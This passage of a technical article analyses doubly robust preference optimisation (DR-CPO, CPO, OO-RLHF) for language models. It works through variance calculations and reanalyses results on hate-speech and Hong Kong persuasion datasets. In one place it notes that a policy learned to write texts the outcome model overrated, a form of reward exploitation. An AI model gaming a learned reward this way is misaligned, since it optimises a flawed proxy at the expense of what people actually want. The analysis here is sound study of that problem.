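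Usually both parts are somewhat wrong. If the library has the generous outcome model and also believes that 40% of its reminders were polite, DR-CPO gives 6.4. That is closer to 6.6 than the outcome term (7.4) or CPO (7.8), because multiplying two small errors gives a smaller one. But if the library believes that only 20% were polite, the polite reminders get a weight of 4, the correction overshoots, and the estimate falls to 5.4, which is further from 6.6 than the outcome model's own estimate. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, similarly found that none of the doubly robust methods they tried beat plain regression in a simulation where both models were moderately wrong.

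Unbiasedness also describes an average over many datasets, while training uses one. The correction can only use texts in that dataset. If the outcome model predicts that longer reminders are always better, the outcome term draws the policy towards 45-word reminders. Readers' scores would reveal the error, but the dataset has no reminders of that length. A bad outcome model can therefore still make DR-CPO learn a bad policy, especially where overlap is poor.

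### OO-RLHF and CPO as parts of DR-CPO

Without the correction, DR-CPO becomes

$$\hat V_{\text{out}}(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \hat g(\tilde X_j)$$

Maximising this is RLHF without the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and with an outcome model trained on numerical responses instead of pairs. Lin and colleagues call this method *offline outcome RLHF* (OO-RLHF) and use it as a baseline. It doesn't use importance weights, so it avoids their instability. But it doesn't correct the outcome model's errors. In the library example, it estimates a policy's value as 7.4 when the true value is 6.6, and collecting more data doesn't change this.

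CPO is also the special case of DR-CPO in which the outcome model predicts zero for every text. The outcome term then disappears, and the correction becomes the CPO estimate. Dudík and colleagues made the same observation about the older estimators. CPO therefore behaves mathematically like DR-CPO with a very bad outcome model, at least when responses are far from zero.

### How much precision the outcome model adds

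Lin and colleagues give the variance of these estimates in their Proposition 4.5. The variance measures how much an estimate would change if the experimenters drew a new dataset of the same size. If the $n$ samples are independent and the outcome model learned from other data, then

$$n \cdot \text{Var}(\hat V_{\text{DR}}) = \mathbb{E}[w^2 \sigma^2] + \text{Var}\big(w\,(g - \hat g)\big) + \frac{n}{m}\,\text{Var}_f(\hat g)$$

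The reader-noise term, $\mathbb{E}[w^2\sigma^2]$, arises because people respond differently to the same text, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of their responses. No outcome model can reduce this term, because it predicts from the text alone. The residual term, $\text{Var}(w(g - \hat g))$, depends on how far the predictions $\hat g$ are from the true average responses $g$. The Monte Carlo term, $\frac{n}{m}\text{Var}_f(\hat g)$, comes from scoring only $m$ of the policy's possible texts, and shrinks as $m$ grows. For CPO, $\hat g$ is zero, so the residual term becomes $\text{Var}(wg)$ and the Monte Carlo term disappears.

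The numbers in this example are invented. Readers respond on a scale from 0 to 100. The texts are similar, so their true average responses $g$ vary little, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. Responses to the same text vary much more, with a standard deviation of 25. The weights have a mean and variance of 1 and are independent of $g$, which keeps the arithmetic simple but also means that this policy's texts are no better on average than those in the data.

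The average squared weight is $1 + 1 = 2$, so reader noise contributes $2 \times 25^2 = 1{,}250$ to every estimate. For CPO, the residual term is

$$\text{Var}(wg) = 2 \times (60^2 + 5^2) - 60^2 = 3{,}650$$

If the outcome model predicts 60 for every text, the difference $g - 60$ has a mean of zero and a variance of 25, so the residual term falls to $2 \times 25 = 50$. A perfect model reduces it to 0. If a model predicts 60 plus a random error that is independent of $g$ and has a standard deviation of 10, the term is $2 \times (25 + 100) = 250$.

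| Outcome model | Reader noise | Residual term | Monte Carlo term, $m = n$ | Total, $m = n$ | Total, $m = 10n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CPO) | 1,250 | 3,650 | 0 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Always predicts 60 | 1,250 | 50 | 0 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Perfect | 1,250 | 0 | 25 | 1,275 | 1,252.5 |
| 60 plus unrelated error | 1,250 | 250 | 100 | 1,600 | 1,510 |

Dividing a total by $n$ and taking the square root gives the typical error of the estimate. With 1,000 samples and 1,000 generated texts, the typical error is 2.21 points for CPO, 1.14 for the constant prediction, 1.13 for the perfect model and 1.26 for the model with unrelated error. CPO would need almost four times as many samples to match the constant prediction's error.

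Nearly all of the improvement comes from knowing that the average response is about 60. Under the example's assumptions, if $\mu$ is the mean of $g$, $s$ its standard deviation and $v$ the variance of the weights, CPO's residual term splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(wg) = v\mu^2 + (1 + v)s^2$$

Predicting the mean removes $v\mu^2$, which is 3,600 here. A model that reads the text can remove at most a further $(1+v)s^2$, which is 50, and with $m = n$ the Monte Carlo term adds back half of that. Such a model can also easily make the estimate worse. If its predictions equalled $g$ plus an independent error of 10 points, the residual term would be 200, four times what remains after predicting the mean. The model is worth using on these texts only if its typical error is below about 5 points, and it has to learn to be that accurate from responses that vary by 25 points for reasons unrelated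 to the text.

When the texts vary more, a model that reads them does better than a constant. If the standard deviation of $g$ were 20, the constant would leave a residual term of 800. A perfect model would remove all of it but add a Monte Carlo term of 400 for $m = n$ or 40 for $m = 10n$.

A constant prediction has a long history in other fields. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, show that a doubly robust estimate with a constant model trains a policy in exactly the same way as a *baseline correction*, which subtracts a fixed number from every response. They also derive the constant that makes the estimate most precise:

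$$\beta^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(w^2 - w)\,Y]}{\mathbb{E}[w^2 - w]}$$

In the example above, this is 60. When weights and responses are related, $\beta^*$ moves towards the responses to heavily weighted texts, because those add the most variance to the estimate.

In their simulated recommendation problems, the estimate with the best constant had a lower error in every setting than the one with a regression model. On logs from the online shop ZOZOTOWN, the average relative error was 10.8% with the constant, 11.4% with the regression model and 12.8% with importance weights alone, but the first two figures have standard deviations of nearly four percentage points, so they are too close to rank. Dudík and colleagues had earlier found that doubly robust estimates were more accurate than importance weighting on nine public datasets. Their accuracy test did not include a constant prediction, so we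 cannot tell from it how much of the gain came from the regression model's predictions for individual cases.

These variances describe the estimate for one given policy, but training follows the gradient, for which Gupta and colleagues derive a different best constant. Subtracting a constant helps the gradient too. With 60 subtracted from each score, training lowers the probability of a text that scored 50 instead of raising it, so the policy can no longer improve its estimate by making the whole dataset more probable. Texts missing from the data now count as average instead of as zero.

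If DR-CPO outperforms CPO, its outcome model may have learned what readers like, or it may have learned little more than their average response, which experimenters could have subtracted from the data before running CPO. OO-RLHF can help to tell these cases apart because it can't improve a policy using a constant prediction. If the model predicts a score of 60 for every text, every policy gets the same score.

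## What happened on human-written and on assembled texts?

Lin and colleagues trained policies with CPO, DR-CPO and OO-RLHF on two datasets. Hate Speech contains social-media comments, and Hong Kong contains the texts assembled by a program. They also included FT, a baseline that learns to write texts like those in the dataset but ignores readers' responses.

### Comments from Reddit and Gab

Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*, collected the comments to train models that post calming replies in hateful conversations. They therefore needed whole conversations that were likely to turn hateful. On Reddit, they took the 200 "hottest" posts from each of ten forums known for toxic talk, searched the comments for words common in hate speech, and kept the conversation around each match. They ran the same search on all posts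 from October 2018 on Gab, a network some users moved to after Twitter blocked them.

Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk then read the conversations, marked the hateful comments and wrote a reply that might discourage the hate speech. They had Facebook's definition of hate speech to refer to, which covers direct attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability. Three workers judged each conversation, and a comment counts as hateful if at least two of them marked it. By that rule, 5,257 of the 22,324 Reddit comments (24%) and 14,614 of the 33,776 Gab posts (43%) are hateful. Lin and colleagues used the comments and labels to train policies to write less hateful text.

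The labels are fairly easy to predict. Qian and colleagues tried logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on weighted counts of words and two-word phrases. It scored a hateful post above a harmless one about 95% of the time on Gab and about 91% on Reddit. Slurs probably make many of the hateful comments easy to identify, and the majority vote had already removed some of the disagreement between readers.

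### Arguments assembled by a program

The Hong Kong texts come from *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, in which the political scientists Fong and Grimmer asked whether Americans become more supportive of Hong Kong's democracy protesters when they learn that the United States has made commitments to the territory. Researchers usually test such a question by writing one text that mentions the commitments and one that doesn't, and showing each to half of the respondents.

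This design is weak because adding an idea to a text always changes other things about it. Fong and Grimmer give the example of Valenzuela and Michelson (2016), who tested whether appeals to ethnic identity get people to vote. The text with the appeal also urged people to vote and named the month of the election, while the comparison text was about recycling. Any of these differences could have affected turnout. Even if two texts differ only in the idea of interest, the result may hold only for that wording. Of the 29 survey experiments that Fong and Grimmer found in two leading political science journals from 2015 to 2019, 97% used a single text per condition.

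Their remedy was to write many versions of each argument, so that the quirks of any one wording would average out. They took seven kinds of argument from speeches in Congress:

- commitment: the promises America made in the Hong Kong Policy Act of 1992
- bravery: the physical risks that protesters took
- mistreatment: China's treatment of its citizens elsewhere
- flags: protesters waving American flags
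- threat: the danger China poses to American security
- economy: Hong Kong's political and economic system
- violation: China's breach of its treaty with the United Kingdom

For each text, the program drew two or three of these arguments and one prewritten passage per argument. A respondent might read a passage about the 1992 act followed by one about American flags.

Accounts differ on how many versions of each argument there were. Fong and Grimmer wrote 100 versions of the commitment passage, varying details such as the tense, the date and whether the act protects Hong Kong's freedom or its autonomy. They report "many" versions of the other six arguments. Lin and colleagues give about 20 per argument, while Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give roughly 15. The program could produce 555,660 different texts. With 100 commitment passages,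 and ignoring the order of passages, that total implies an average of 17 to 19 versions of each other argument, so 15 and 20 are both reasonable approximations for those six.

Fong and Grimmer ran the experiment on 1,983 people in December 2019 and on another 2,072 in October 2020. Each person read one randomly assigned text and then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the United States should help the protesters. Across both rounds, participants read fewer than 1% of the possible texts.

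Mentioning the commitments raised ratings by 5.2 points in the first experiment and 2.7 in the second, with standard errors of 1.7 and 1.2. None of the other six arguments had an effect distinguishable from zero. Passages about the commitments may often mention dates, which could themselves move readers. Because some versions had dates and others didn't, Fong and Grimmer could adjust for them without running a new experiment, and the first estimate only fell to 4.7 points.

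The design suits this purpose well because the researchers needed only an average difference between two groups of texts. They didn't have to predict responses to particular texts, which an outcome model has to do.

### How the policies were trained and judged

<br>

All the policies began as Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues first fine-tuned it on each dataset's texts to produce the FT baseline, then applied CPO, DR-CPO or OO-RLHF. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Because LoRA trains so few parameters, they expected only small differences between methods.

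Their implementation departs from the formulas in two ways. First, they estimated the probability of each text in the data with another copy of Llama 2, fine-tuned on the same texts, even for Hong Kong, where the program's own probabilities are known. Second, they generated the texts for the outcome term with the original Llama 2 and used importance weights to adjust for the difference between that model and the policy. The formula requires texts from the policy itself, which would mean generating new ones whenever training changed it. The version of OO-RLHF they tested therefore does use importance weights, but only on generated texts.

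The outcome models differed too. For Hate Speech, Lin and colleagues trained another Llama 2 7B to predict the label. For the Hong Kong ratings, which language models predicted poorly, they used linear regression on features from Empath, a lexicon that groups words by topic.

GPT-4 then compared the policies' continuations of 2,000 prompts per dataset, in random order. For Hate Speech, it had to pick the less hateful text, using a definition similar to the one the crowdworkers had used. For Hong Kong, it had to pick the text that argued more convincingly for American support of the protesters.

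### Which method won

The table gives win rates with 95% confidence intervals. A method beats its opponent by more than chance if the whole interval lies above 50%.

| Comparison | Hate Speech | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| DR-CPO against FT | 52.4% (50.2–54.6) | 47.7% (45.5–49.9) |
| DR-CPO against OO-RLHF | 56.0% (53.8–58.2) | 48.2% (46.0–50.4) |
| DR-CPO against CPO | 51.8% (49.6–54.0) | 44.1% (41.9–46.3) |
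| CPO against FT | 51.7% (49.5–53.9) | 52.8% (50.6–55.0) |
| CPO against OO-RLHF | 53.8% (51.6–56.0) | 54.2% (52.0–56.4) |

On Hate Speech, DR-CPO beat both baselines. Its lead over CPO could be due to chance, so the evidence that the outcome model helped is weak even on the dataset that suited it. On Hong Kong, CPO did best, and adding the outcome model (DR-CPO) made the policy slightly worse than FT, which ignores readers.

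CPO's win rates against FT and OO-RLHF differ by about one point or less between the datasets, well within chance. CPO and DR-CPO changed places because DR-CPO got worse. DR-CPO's win rate against CPO fell by 7.7 points, far more than chance in the choice of prompts would explain, although the intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

Lin and colleagues don't report a win rate for OO-RLHF against FT, the baseline that ignored responses. That comparison would show whether an outcome model alone can improve a policy. But on both datasets, CPO and DR-CPO each had a higher win rate against OO-RLHF than against FT, which suggests that OO-RLHF did no better than FT, even on Hate Speech.

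### What the estimated rewards add

Lin and colleagues' second measure was each policy's expected reward, which they computed using DR-CPO's estimate of the policy's value. The table splits that estimate into the outcome term and the correction.

| Dataset | Policy | Outcome term | Correction | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate Speech | FT | 0.242 | −0.024 | 0.219 |
| Hate Speech | OO-RLHF | 0.249 | −0.006 | 0.244 |
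| Hate Speech | CPO | 0.242 | −0.012 | 0.230 |
| Hate Speech | DR-CPO | 0.250 | −0.005 | 0.245 |
| Hong Kong | FT | 24.761 | −0.256 | 24.505 |
| Hong Kong | OO-RLHF | 25.009 | −2.753 | 22.256 |
| Hong Kong | CPO | 24.715 | 1.254 | 25.969 |
| Hong Kong | DR-CPO | 24.893 | 0.269 | 25.162 |

The column that the paper labels "CPO reward" must be the correction. It contains negative values, which a weighted average of ratings between 0 and 100 can't produce, and it and the outcome term add up to the total, give or take rounding. Lin and colleagues also stabilised the values to prevent numerical overflow, so a reward of 25 is not 25 points on the respondents' scale.

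On Hate Speech, the outcome term and the correction rank the policies in the same order, apart from a tie. On Hong Kong, they rank them in almost the opposite order. OO-RLHF has the highest outcome term and by far the lowest correction, so its policy learned to write texts that the regression overrated, much as the library's policy learned to pad its reminders. DR-CPO was supposed to maximise the total, but CPO reached a higher total without using the regression.

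These figures have no confidence intervals and depend on unstable importance weights, so the smaller gaps may not reflect real differences. They also sometimes conflict with the win rates. For example, DR-CPO has a higher expected reward than FT on Hong Kong, but GPT-4 chose FT's texts more often.

### The explanation that Lin and colleagues offer

Lin and colleagues suggest that CPO may be especially strong when the distribution of texts is well controlled or easy to estimate, as when a program picks passages at random. This could explain an improvement in CPO, but CPO's win rates against the baselines were about the same on both datasets. The suggestion is a weaker explanation of why DR-CPO fell behind FT.

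They also suggest that the outcome model's task was too hard. They had chosen Hong Kong as the more challenging dataset, because its texts all concern one topic and its ratings are complex and noisy. A poor outcome model can add noise to DR-CPO's estimate. As further evidence, they point out that OO-RLHF had a lower expected reward than FT.

Imai and Nakamura had a similar difficulty when they used the Hong Kong data to test ways of estimating the effect of the commitment argument. For the first experiment, an outcome model built on the language model BERT estimated the effect at 26.6 points, about five times the original estimate of 5.2. For the second, it estimated 1.7 points, much closer to the original 2.7.

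Lin and colleagues attribute DR-CPO's weak result on the assembled texts to "possible difficulty in learning the outcome model itself". They suggest that because a program built the texts, they are similar to one another and read somewhat artificially, which may have made it harder to learn what readers respond to.

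## Why can assembled texts make an outcome model hard to learn?

An outcome model learns which features distinguish texts that get better responses from those that get worse ones. The Hong Kong texts offer little contrast because they all ask for American support for the same protesters, and the program drew on a stock of only about 200 passages. Lin and colleagues don't report how accurately their regression predicted the ratings, but Fong and Grimmer's published estimates allow a rough calculation of how hard the task was.

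### Similar texts, very different readers

An outcome model predicts from the text alone, so it can explain differences between the texts' average responses, $g(x)$, but not between readers of the same text. The largest share of the variance in ratings that any outcome model can explain is therefore

$$\frac{\text{Var}(g)}{\text{Var}(g) + \sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between those readers. Suppose, as in the earlier numerical example, that the true averages have a standard deviation of 5 points and readers of the same text differ by 25. The share is then $25/(25 + 625)$, or 3.8%, so even a perfect model would leave 96% of the variance unexplained. If the true averages and the differences between readers both follow a bell curve, and two people read two different texts, the text with the higher true average gets the higher rating only about 56% of the time. On Gab, by contrast,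 Qian and colleagues' simple model of word counts scored a hateful post above a harmless one about 95% of the time.

The real ratings are probably noisier than in this example. In October 2020, Fong and Grimmer estimated the effect of the commitment argument from 2,072 readers, with a standard error of 1.23 points. If half of the texts contained the argument, a standard error of that size implies that ratings varied by about 28 points for reasons other than the seven arguments:

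$$\sigma \approx \frac{1.23 \times \sqrt{2{,}072}}{2} \approx 28$$

The arguments account for very little of the variance in ratings. An argument that appears in half of the texts and raises ratings by 5.2 points, the larger of the two estimates for the commitments, contributes $(5.2/2)^2$, or 6.8, which is less than 1% of the total variance of nearly 800. Differences in wording may also add to $\text{Var}(g)$, but the published estimates don't show how much.

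Learning is still possible when the share is low, because DR-CPO needs the average response to a text, not each person's rating, and individual differences average out over enough readers. But when texts are this similar, the model has to be very accurate to do better than a constant prediction.

### Hundreds of passages, a few thousand readings

Almost everyone in the experiment read a text that nobody else in the same round read. There are roughly 15,000 possible two-argument texts and hundreds of thousands of longer ones. A model that treated each text as a separate case would have one rating per text, with an error of about 28 points. A model can do better only by pooling texts that share something, most obviously passages.

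Suppose that half of October's texts had three arguments and that half mentioned the commitments. The 2,072 readers then read about 5,180 passages in total. About 1,036 of these were commitment passages, which came in 100 versions, so each version had about 10 readers. Each of the other six arguments was read about 690 times across about 18 versions, or 38 readers per version. Dividing 28 by the square root of the number of readers gives a standard error of 8.7 points for a commitment passage and 4.5 for any other.

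Pooling both rounds of the experiment would reduce these errors to about 6.2 and 3.2 points. If every argument had only 15 versions, the approximate number Imai and Nakamura give, each passage would have about 49 readers in a single round and a standard error of 4 points. The passages would then be somewhat easier to learn.

Most versions of an argument probably differ by less than 4 points. For example, two commitment passages might differ only in whether they give the date as "1992" or "27 years ago". To measure each passage to within 2 points, Fong and Grimmer would have needed about 10,600 readers for the six other arguments and about 39,000 for the commitments.

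These figures are also based on the assumption that a passage has the same effect wherever it appears, which may be wrong. In *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) combined the two rounds, kept the 2,085 people who had read two-part texts, and estimated how support would change if the commitments appeared more often in the first or the second position. The estimated average rating changed noticeably when they appeared more often in the first position, and much less when they appeared more often in the second. They analysed average ratings and didn't report how well their model predicted individual ones.

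An outcome model with one effect per passage would combine the passage's effects in the two positions. Estimating each position separately would avoid this, but each estimate would use about half as many readers. For a commitment passage in a two-part text, that could be two or three people per round.

### Word categories instead of arguments

An outcome model can represent a text by a few features that matter to readers, instead of learning about each passage separately. Thousands of ratings can then inform each feature, but the features are hard to choose.

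Lin and colleagues used a linear regression that gave each of Empath's word categories a weight. They turned to these categories after language models did poorly, which they blamed partly on the small dataset.

Different arguments can use words from the same category. Among the sample texts that Nakamura and Imai reproduce, one passage describes police brutality against the protesters and another recalls the massacre in Tiananmen Square. A category for violent words would include words from both, although one passage is about the dangers that protesters face and the other is about how China has treated its citizens. Similarly, a passage on Hong Kong's system praises its economic freedom, and a commitment passage mentions the freedoms that Congress promised to protect. A regression with one weight for words about freedom would apply it to both arguments, even though only the commitments had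 a clear effect on readers.

The reverse also happens: two commitment passages can get different scores because one mentions freedom and the other autonomy.

Adding categories may separate the arguments better, but the regression then has more weights to estimate from the same ratings. If a linear regression has $k$ features and no penalty on large weights, reader noise alone gives its predictions a typical error of about

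$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

on texts like those in the training data. The table applies this to one round of 2,072 readers and a noise level of 28 points. It leaves out errors from choosing the wrong features.

| Features in the regression | Number of weights | Typical error from reader noise |
|---|---|---|
| The seven arguments | 7 | 1.6 points |
| Word categories | 50 | 4.3 points |
| Word categories | 100 | 6.2 points |
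| Every passage separately | About 208 | 8.9 points |

If the true averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, a regression with more than about 66 features predicts them less accurately than a constant would, even if its features capture everything that matters. A smaller spread lowers this limit. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of categories in their regression, so it isn't clear whether it exceeded the limit. Statisticians often reduce this kind of error by shrinking uncertain weights towards zero, but Lin and colleagues describe theirs as a standard linear regression.

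### Scoring texts of another kind

The calculations so far concern predictions for assembled texts, but in DR-CPO and OO-RLHF the outcome model also has to score texts generated by the original Llama 2. Lin and colleagues chose Llama 2 because its texts are more diverse than those of a model fine-tuned on the dataset, and reasoned that a good outcome model would still predict responses to them well. However, a regression can fit the assembled texts and still be badly wrong about freely written ones.

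Suppose the assembled texts each contain zero to three words about freedom, and the regression adds 3 points for each such word. It predicts 65 points for a text with none and 74 for a text with three, which may be about right. But if Llama 2 writes an essay on liberty with 15 of these words, the regression predicts 110 on a scale that ends at 100. The ratings don't show where the effect levels off, because no reader saw a text with more than three.

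Reader noise also matters more at a distance. For a regression with a single feature, the standard error of the predicted average at the value $x$ is

$$\text{SE}(x) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{1 + \frac{(x - \bar{x})^2}{s^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the feature's average in the training texts and $s$ its standard deviation. With 2,072 readers and a noise level of 28 points, the error is 0.6 points for an average text. For a text 10 standard deviations from the average, it is 6.2 points, even if the true relationship is a perfectly straight line. If the training texts average one word about freedom with a standard deviation of one, a text with 11 such words is that far away.

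Generating more texts doesn't help, because these errors don't cancel out. The importance weights in Lin and colleagues' version of the outcome term offer some protection, because they reduce the influence of texts the policy is unlikely to write. But a policy can raise its estimated value by making overrated texts more likely, which also increases their importance weights.

Lin and colleagues' results don't show how much damage this did. OO-RLHF's policy had a large negative correction on Hong Kong, but the correction compares predictions with readers' ratings, which exist only for the assembled texts, so it is evidence that the regression made mistakes on the kind of text it was trained on. People would have to rate some of Llama 2's own texts to measure the regression's errors on them.

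### Using the program's own records

There is good reason to expect assembled texts to be easier to learn from than ordinary ones. The program records which of the seven arguments each text contains, so experimenters can use these arguments as features without having to infer them from the words, as they would have to with a Reddit comment.

Fong and Grimmer analysed the ratings this way, using a linear regression with a yes-or-no indicator for each argument. The table gives the estimated effect of including each argument, with standard errors in brackets.

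| Argument | December 2019 | October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 5.23 (1.74) | 2.68 (1.23) |
| Bravery | −0.72 (1.82) | 1.85 (1.38) |
| Mistreatment | 0.97 (1.77) | 0.14 (1.39) |
| Flags | 0.04 (1.81) | −2.12 (1.41) |
| Threat | −2.50 (1.86) | −2.07 (1.36) |
| Economy | −0.44 (1.84) | −0.94 (1.35) |
| Violation | −0.98 (1.81) | 0.75 (1.38) |

Weighting the two rounds by their precision gives a combined effect of about 3.5 points for the commitments (standard error 1.0). The threat argument may have lowered support, with a combined effect of −2.2 points (standard error 1.1), but with six arguments besides the commitments, one result of that size could easily arise by chance. The estimates for bravery, flags and violation change sign between the rounds.

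The indicators remove much of the difficulty with passages and word categories, because each estimate uses data from hundreds of readers and an argument counts as the same one however the program words it. The indicators also limit extrapolation. October's regression starts at 69.0 points and adds or subtracts the effects in the table, so no combination of arguments can take a prediction below 63.9 or above 74.5.

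To use such a model in DR-CPO, experimenters would still have to label the generated texts, because the program has no records for them. A person or a language model would have to decide, for example, whether a general remark about America's friendship with Hong Kong counts as a commitment. Many of Llama 2's texts might contain none of the seven arguments, and the regression would give all of these the same score, however persuasive they were.

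A regression that is easy to fit may still not be very useful. If we again assume that half of October's texts had three arguments and half mentioned the commitments, the regression's predictions have a standard deviation of only about 2.4 points. Even if the arguments had no effect, reader noise would produce a spread of about 1.6 points. The regression may therefore be only slightly more accurate than predicting the same rating for every text, although pooling both rounds would improve it.

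Experimenters would have trouble telling whether the seven-indicator model was better than predicting the overall average. The usual check is to hold back some ratings and compare the models' average squared errors on them. If the October estimates were exactly right, predicting the overall average would give a squared error of about 790, and the seven-indicator model about 784. With 400 held-back ratings, the difference between these errors would have a standard error of nearly 7, so the worse model would often have the lower error.

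### The same ratings in different representations

Imai and Nakamura's reanalysis of the experiment compares several ways of representing the texts. They wanted to estimate the effect of the commitment argument while accounting for everything else in a text that might influence readers. The program had chosen the arguments at random, so they treated the original regression on seven indicators as a reasonable approximation to the truth. They then tried three methods that work from the text itself:

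- An outcome model built on BERT predicts the rating from the text and from whether it mentions the commitments.
- A doubly robust method also uses BERT, but adds a weighted correction based on the observed ratings.
- Their own method, GenAI-Powered Inference (GPI), has the language model Llama 3 repeat each text and records the numbers inside the model as it does so. A smaller network then condenses these into a summary of the features that influence ratings, apart from the commitments.

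The table gives each method's estimate in points, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Method | December 2019 | October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven indicators | 5.2 (1.8 to 8.6) | 2.7 (0.3 to 5.1) |
| GPI | 6.2 (2.8 to 9.6) | 2.0 (−0.8 to 4.9) |
| BERT outcome model | 26.6 (25.5 to 27.7) | 1.7 (1.3 to 2.0) |
| BERT with correction | 24.4 (20.2 to 28.6) | 2.8 (−0.5 to 6.1) |

All four methods give similar estimates for October. For December, the BERT outcome model is off by about 21 points if the original estimate is right. The correction, which has the same form as the one in DR-CPO, removes only about a tenth of that gap.

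The BERT outcome model's confidence intervals would not have revealed the failure. In both rounds, they are much narrower than those of the original regression, although the ratings are the same. Imai and Nakamura found similar overconfidence outside the Hong Kong texts, in simulations based on biographies of political candidates, where they knew the true effects. As they made other features of the biographies more misleading, the share of the outcome model's 95% intervals that contained the true effect fell from 12% to 5% and then to zero.

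A difference in how Fong and Grimmer assembled the texts may explain why BERT did so much worse in December. In that round, every text with three arguments included the commitments, so a model that took account of length had no direct evidence of how a three-argument text without them would score. Nakamura and Imai left the three-argument texts out of their study of sentence order for this reason. In October, the program avoided the problem by choosing the number of arguments and the presence of the commitments independently.

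Imai and Nakamura also measured how closely each method's summary of the other features was tied to the commitments. A score near zero means the two are well separated. The BERT methods scored 0.28 in December and 0.07 in October, while GPI scored 0.04 both times.

*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) describes the trade-off behind this problem. A more detailed representation of a text gives an outcome model more information to predict with, but it also makes it more likely that some kinds of text appear almost only with the feature under study, or almost only without it. The data then offer no fair comparison for those texts, and the importance weights meant to correct for this become extreme. A short list of indicators avoids the problem by leaving out most of the text, but it may omit something that readers care about.

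The trade-off affects DR-CPO differently because its importance weights come from the probabilities of whole texts rather than the outcome model's features. A more detailed representation in the outcome model wouldn't make these weights more extreme, but it could still lead the model to attribute one feature's effect to another, as with thanks and length in the library's reminders.

How hard it is to learn from assembled texts therefore depends on how well the representation suits them. GPI worked on the texts from both rounds, while BERT worked well only on October's, in which the program had combined the same kinds of argument more carefully. GPI might also make a better outcome model for DR-CPO than the Empath regression, but we can't tell from Imai and Nakamura's comparison, because a method can estimate the average effect of one argument accurately and still predict poorly how people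 will respond to a particular text. Whatever the representation, learning effects of a few points when the noise is 28 points requires more ratings, or texts that differ more in how people respond to them.

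## Was the artificial text really the cause?

In the first version of *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences* (2024), Lin and colleagues report that outcome models trained on the Hong Kong texts performed and generalised poorly. They observed the poor performance, but their attribution of it to artificial, similar texts is a guess. They also infer, without testing it separately, that the poor outcome model made DR-CPO lose to CPO. None of their experiments changed who wrote the texts while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the datasets could explain the results just as well.

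### What else differed between the datasets

| | Hate Speech | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Reddit and Gab users | A program combining prewritten passages |
| Topics | Whatever users were discussing | American support for the protesters |
| Response | Hateful or not, by majority of three crowdworkers | One person's rating from 0 to 100 |
| What the response describes | The text | The reader's own opinion |
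| Size of the source data | 56,100 comments | 4,055 readings |
| Outcome model | Llama 2 7B | Linear regression on word categories |
| Probability of each text | Unknown | Set by the program |

The type of response probably matters more than who wrote the text. A crowdworker who marks a comment as hateful is describing the comment, and two colleagues check the answer. A respondent who rates how far the United States should help Hong Kong is giving a political opinion that they mostly held before reading anything. Replacing the assembled texts with real speeches wouldn't change that. If ratings of the same text have a standard deviation of about 28 points, the texts' true averages would need a standard deviation of 14 points for even a perfect outcome model to explain a fifth of the variance. The commitment argument, the only one with a clear effect, moved ratings by 5.2 points at most.

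The amount of data differs too. Reader noise alone would give a regression on 100 word categories a typical error of about 4.4 points with 4,055 readings, falling to about 1.2 points with 56,100 readings of the same assembled texts.

Similar texts and artificial texts are also separate problems. A thousand human-written letters from voters asking Congress to support the protesters might give an outcome model as little contrast as Fong and Grimmer's texts do. A program could also assemble texts on fifty different topics.

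The type of outcome model is a weaker explanation. On the hate speech data, Qian and colleagues' logistic regression on word counts already predicted the labels well, so a simple model would probably have been enough. On the Hong Kong data, Lin and colleagues turned to linear regression only after language models had failed.

The remaining possible explanation is the probabilities of the texts, which Lin and colleagues suggest were known well enough to help CPO. But DR-CPO uses the same probabilities and is doubly robust, so the probabilities should have protected it from a bad regression. That protection depends on how accurately the probabilities were estimated. Lin and colleagues used estimates even for Hong Kong, because the frequencies of texts in a sample don't exactly match the program's probabilities.

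### Training the outcome model on reversed ratings

Lin and colleagues trained a second, deliberately worse outcome model to test what happens when something other than the text distorts the responses. They chose the most extreme distortion they could think of, reversing the sign of every Hong Kong rating in the model's training data, so that 80 became −80. They left the ratings in DR-CPO's correction unchanged.

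A linear regression fitted to reversed ratings makes exactly reversed predictions, so the texts it ranked highest now come last. For each method, GPT-4 compared 600 pairs of texts, each with one text from a policy trained with the normal outcome model and one from a policy trained with the reversed model. CPO has no outcome model, so its two policies differed only by chance in training.

| Method | Win rate of the normal version over the reversed one | 95% confidence interval |
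|---|---|---|
| OO-RLHF | 54.6% | 50.6–58.6 |
| CPO | 50.5% | 46.5–54.5 |
| DR-CPO | 45.6% | 41.6–49.6 |

As expected, OO-RLHF did worse with the reversed model, but not much worse. A policy trained to write text that the regression scored as least persuasive still won 45.4% of its comparisons, which suggests that the regression had learned little about what GPT-4 rates as persuasive.

DR-CPO did better with the reversed model. Lin and colleagues count this as evidence that the method is robust, and leave the improvement to future work. But if the method were robust, the win rate would be about 50%. If the choice of outcome model made no difference, a result at least this far from 50% would occur about 3% of the time, so the improvement may be due to chance. The nine-point gap between OO-RLHF and DR-CPO is harder to attribute to the choice of prompts, although each figure comes from a single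 pair of training runs.

This counts against Lin and colleagues' preferred explanation. If DR-CPO lost to CPO because its regression was bad, a regression that gets everything backwards should have made it lose by more.

### The average rating as a hidden push

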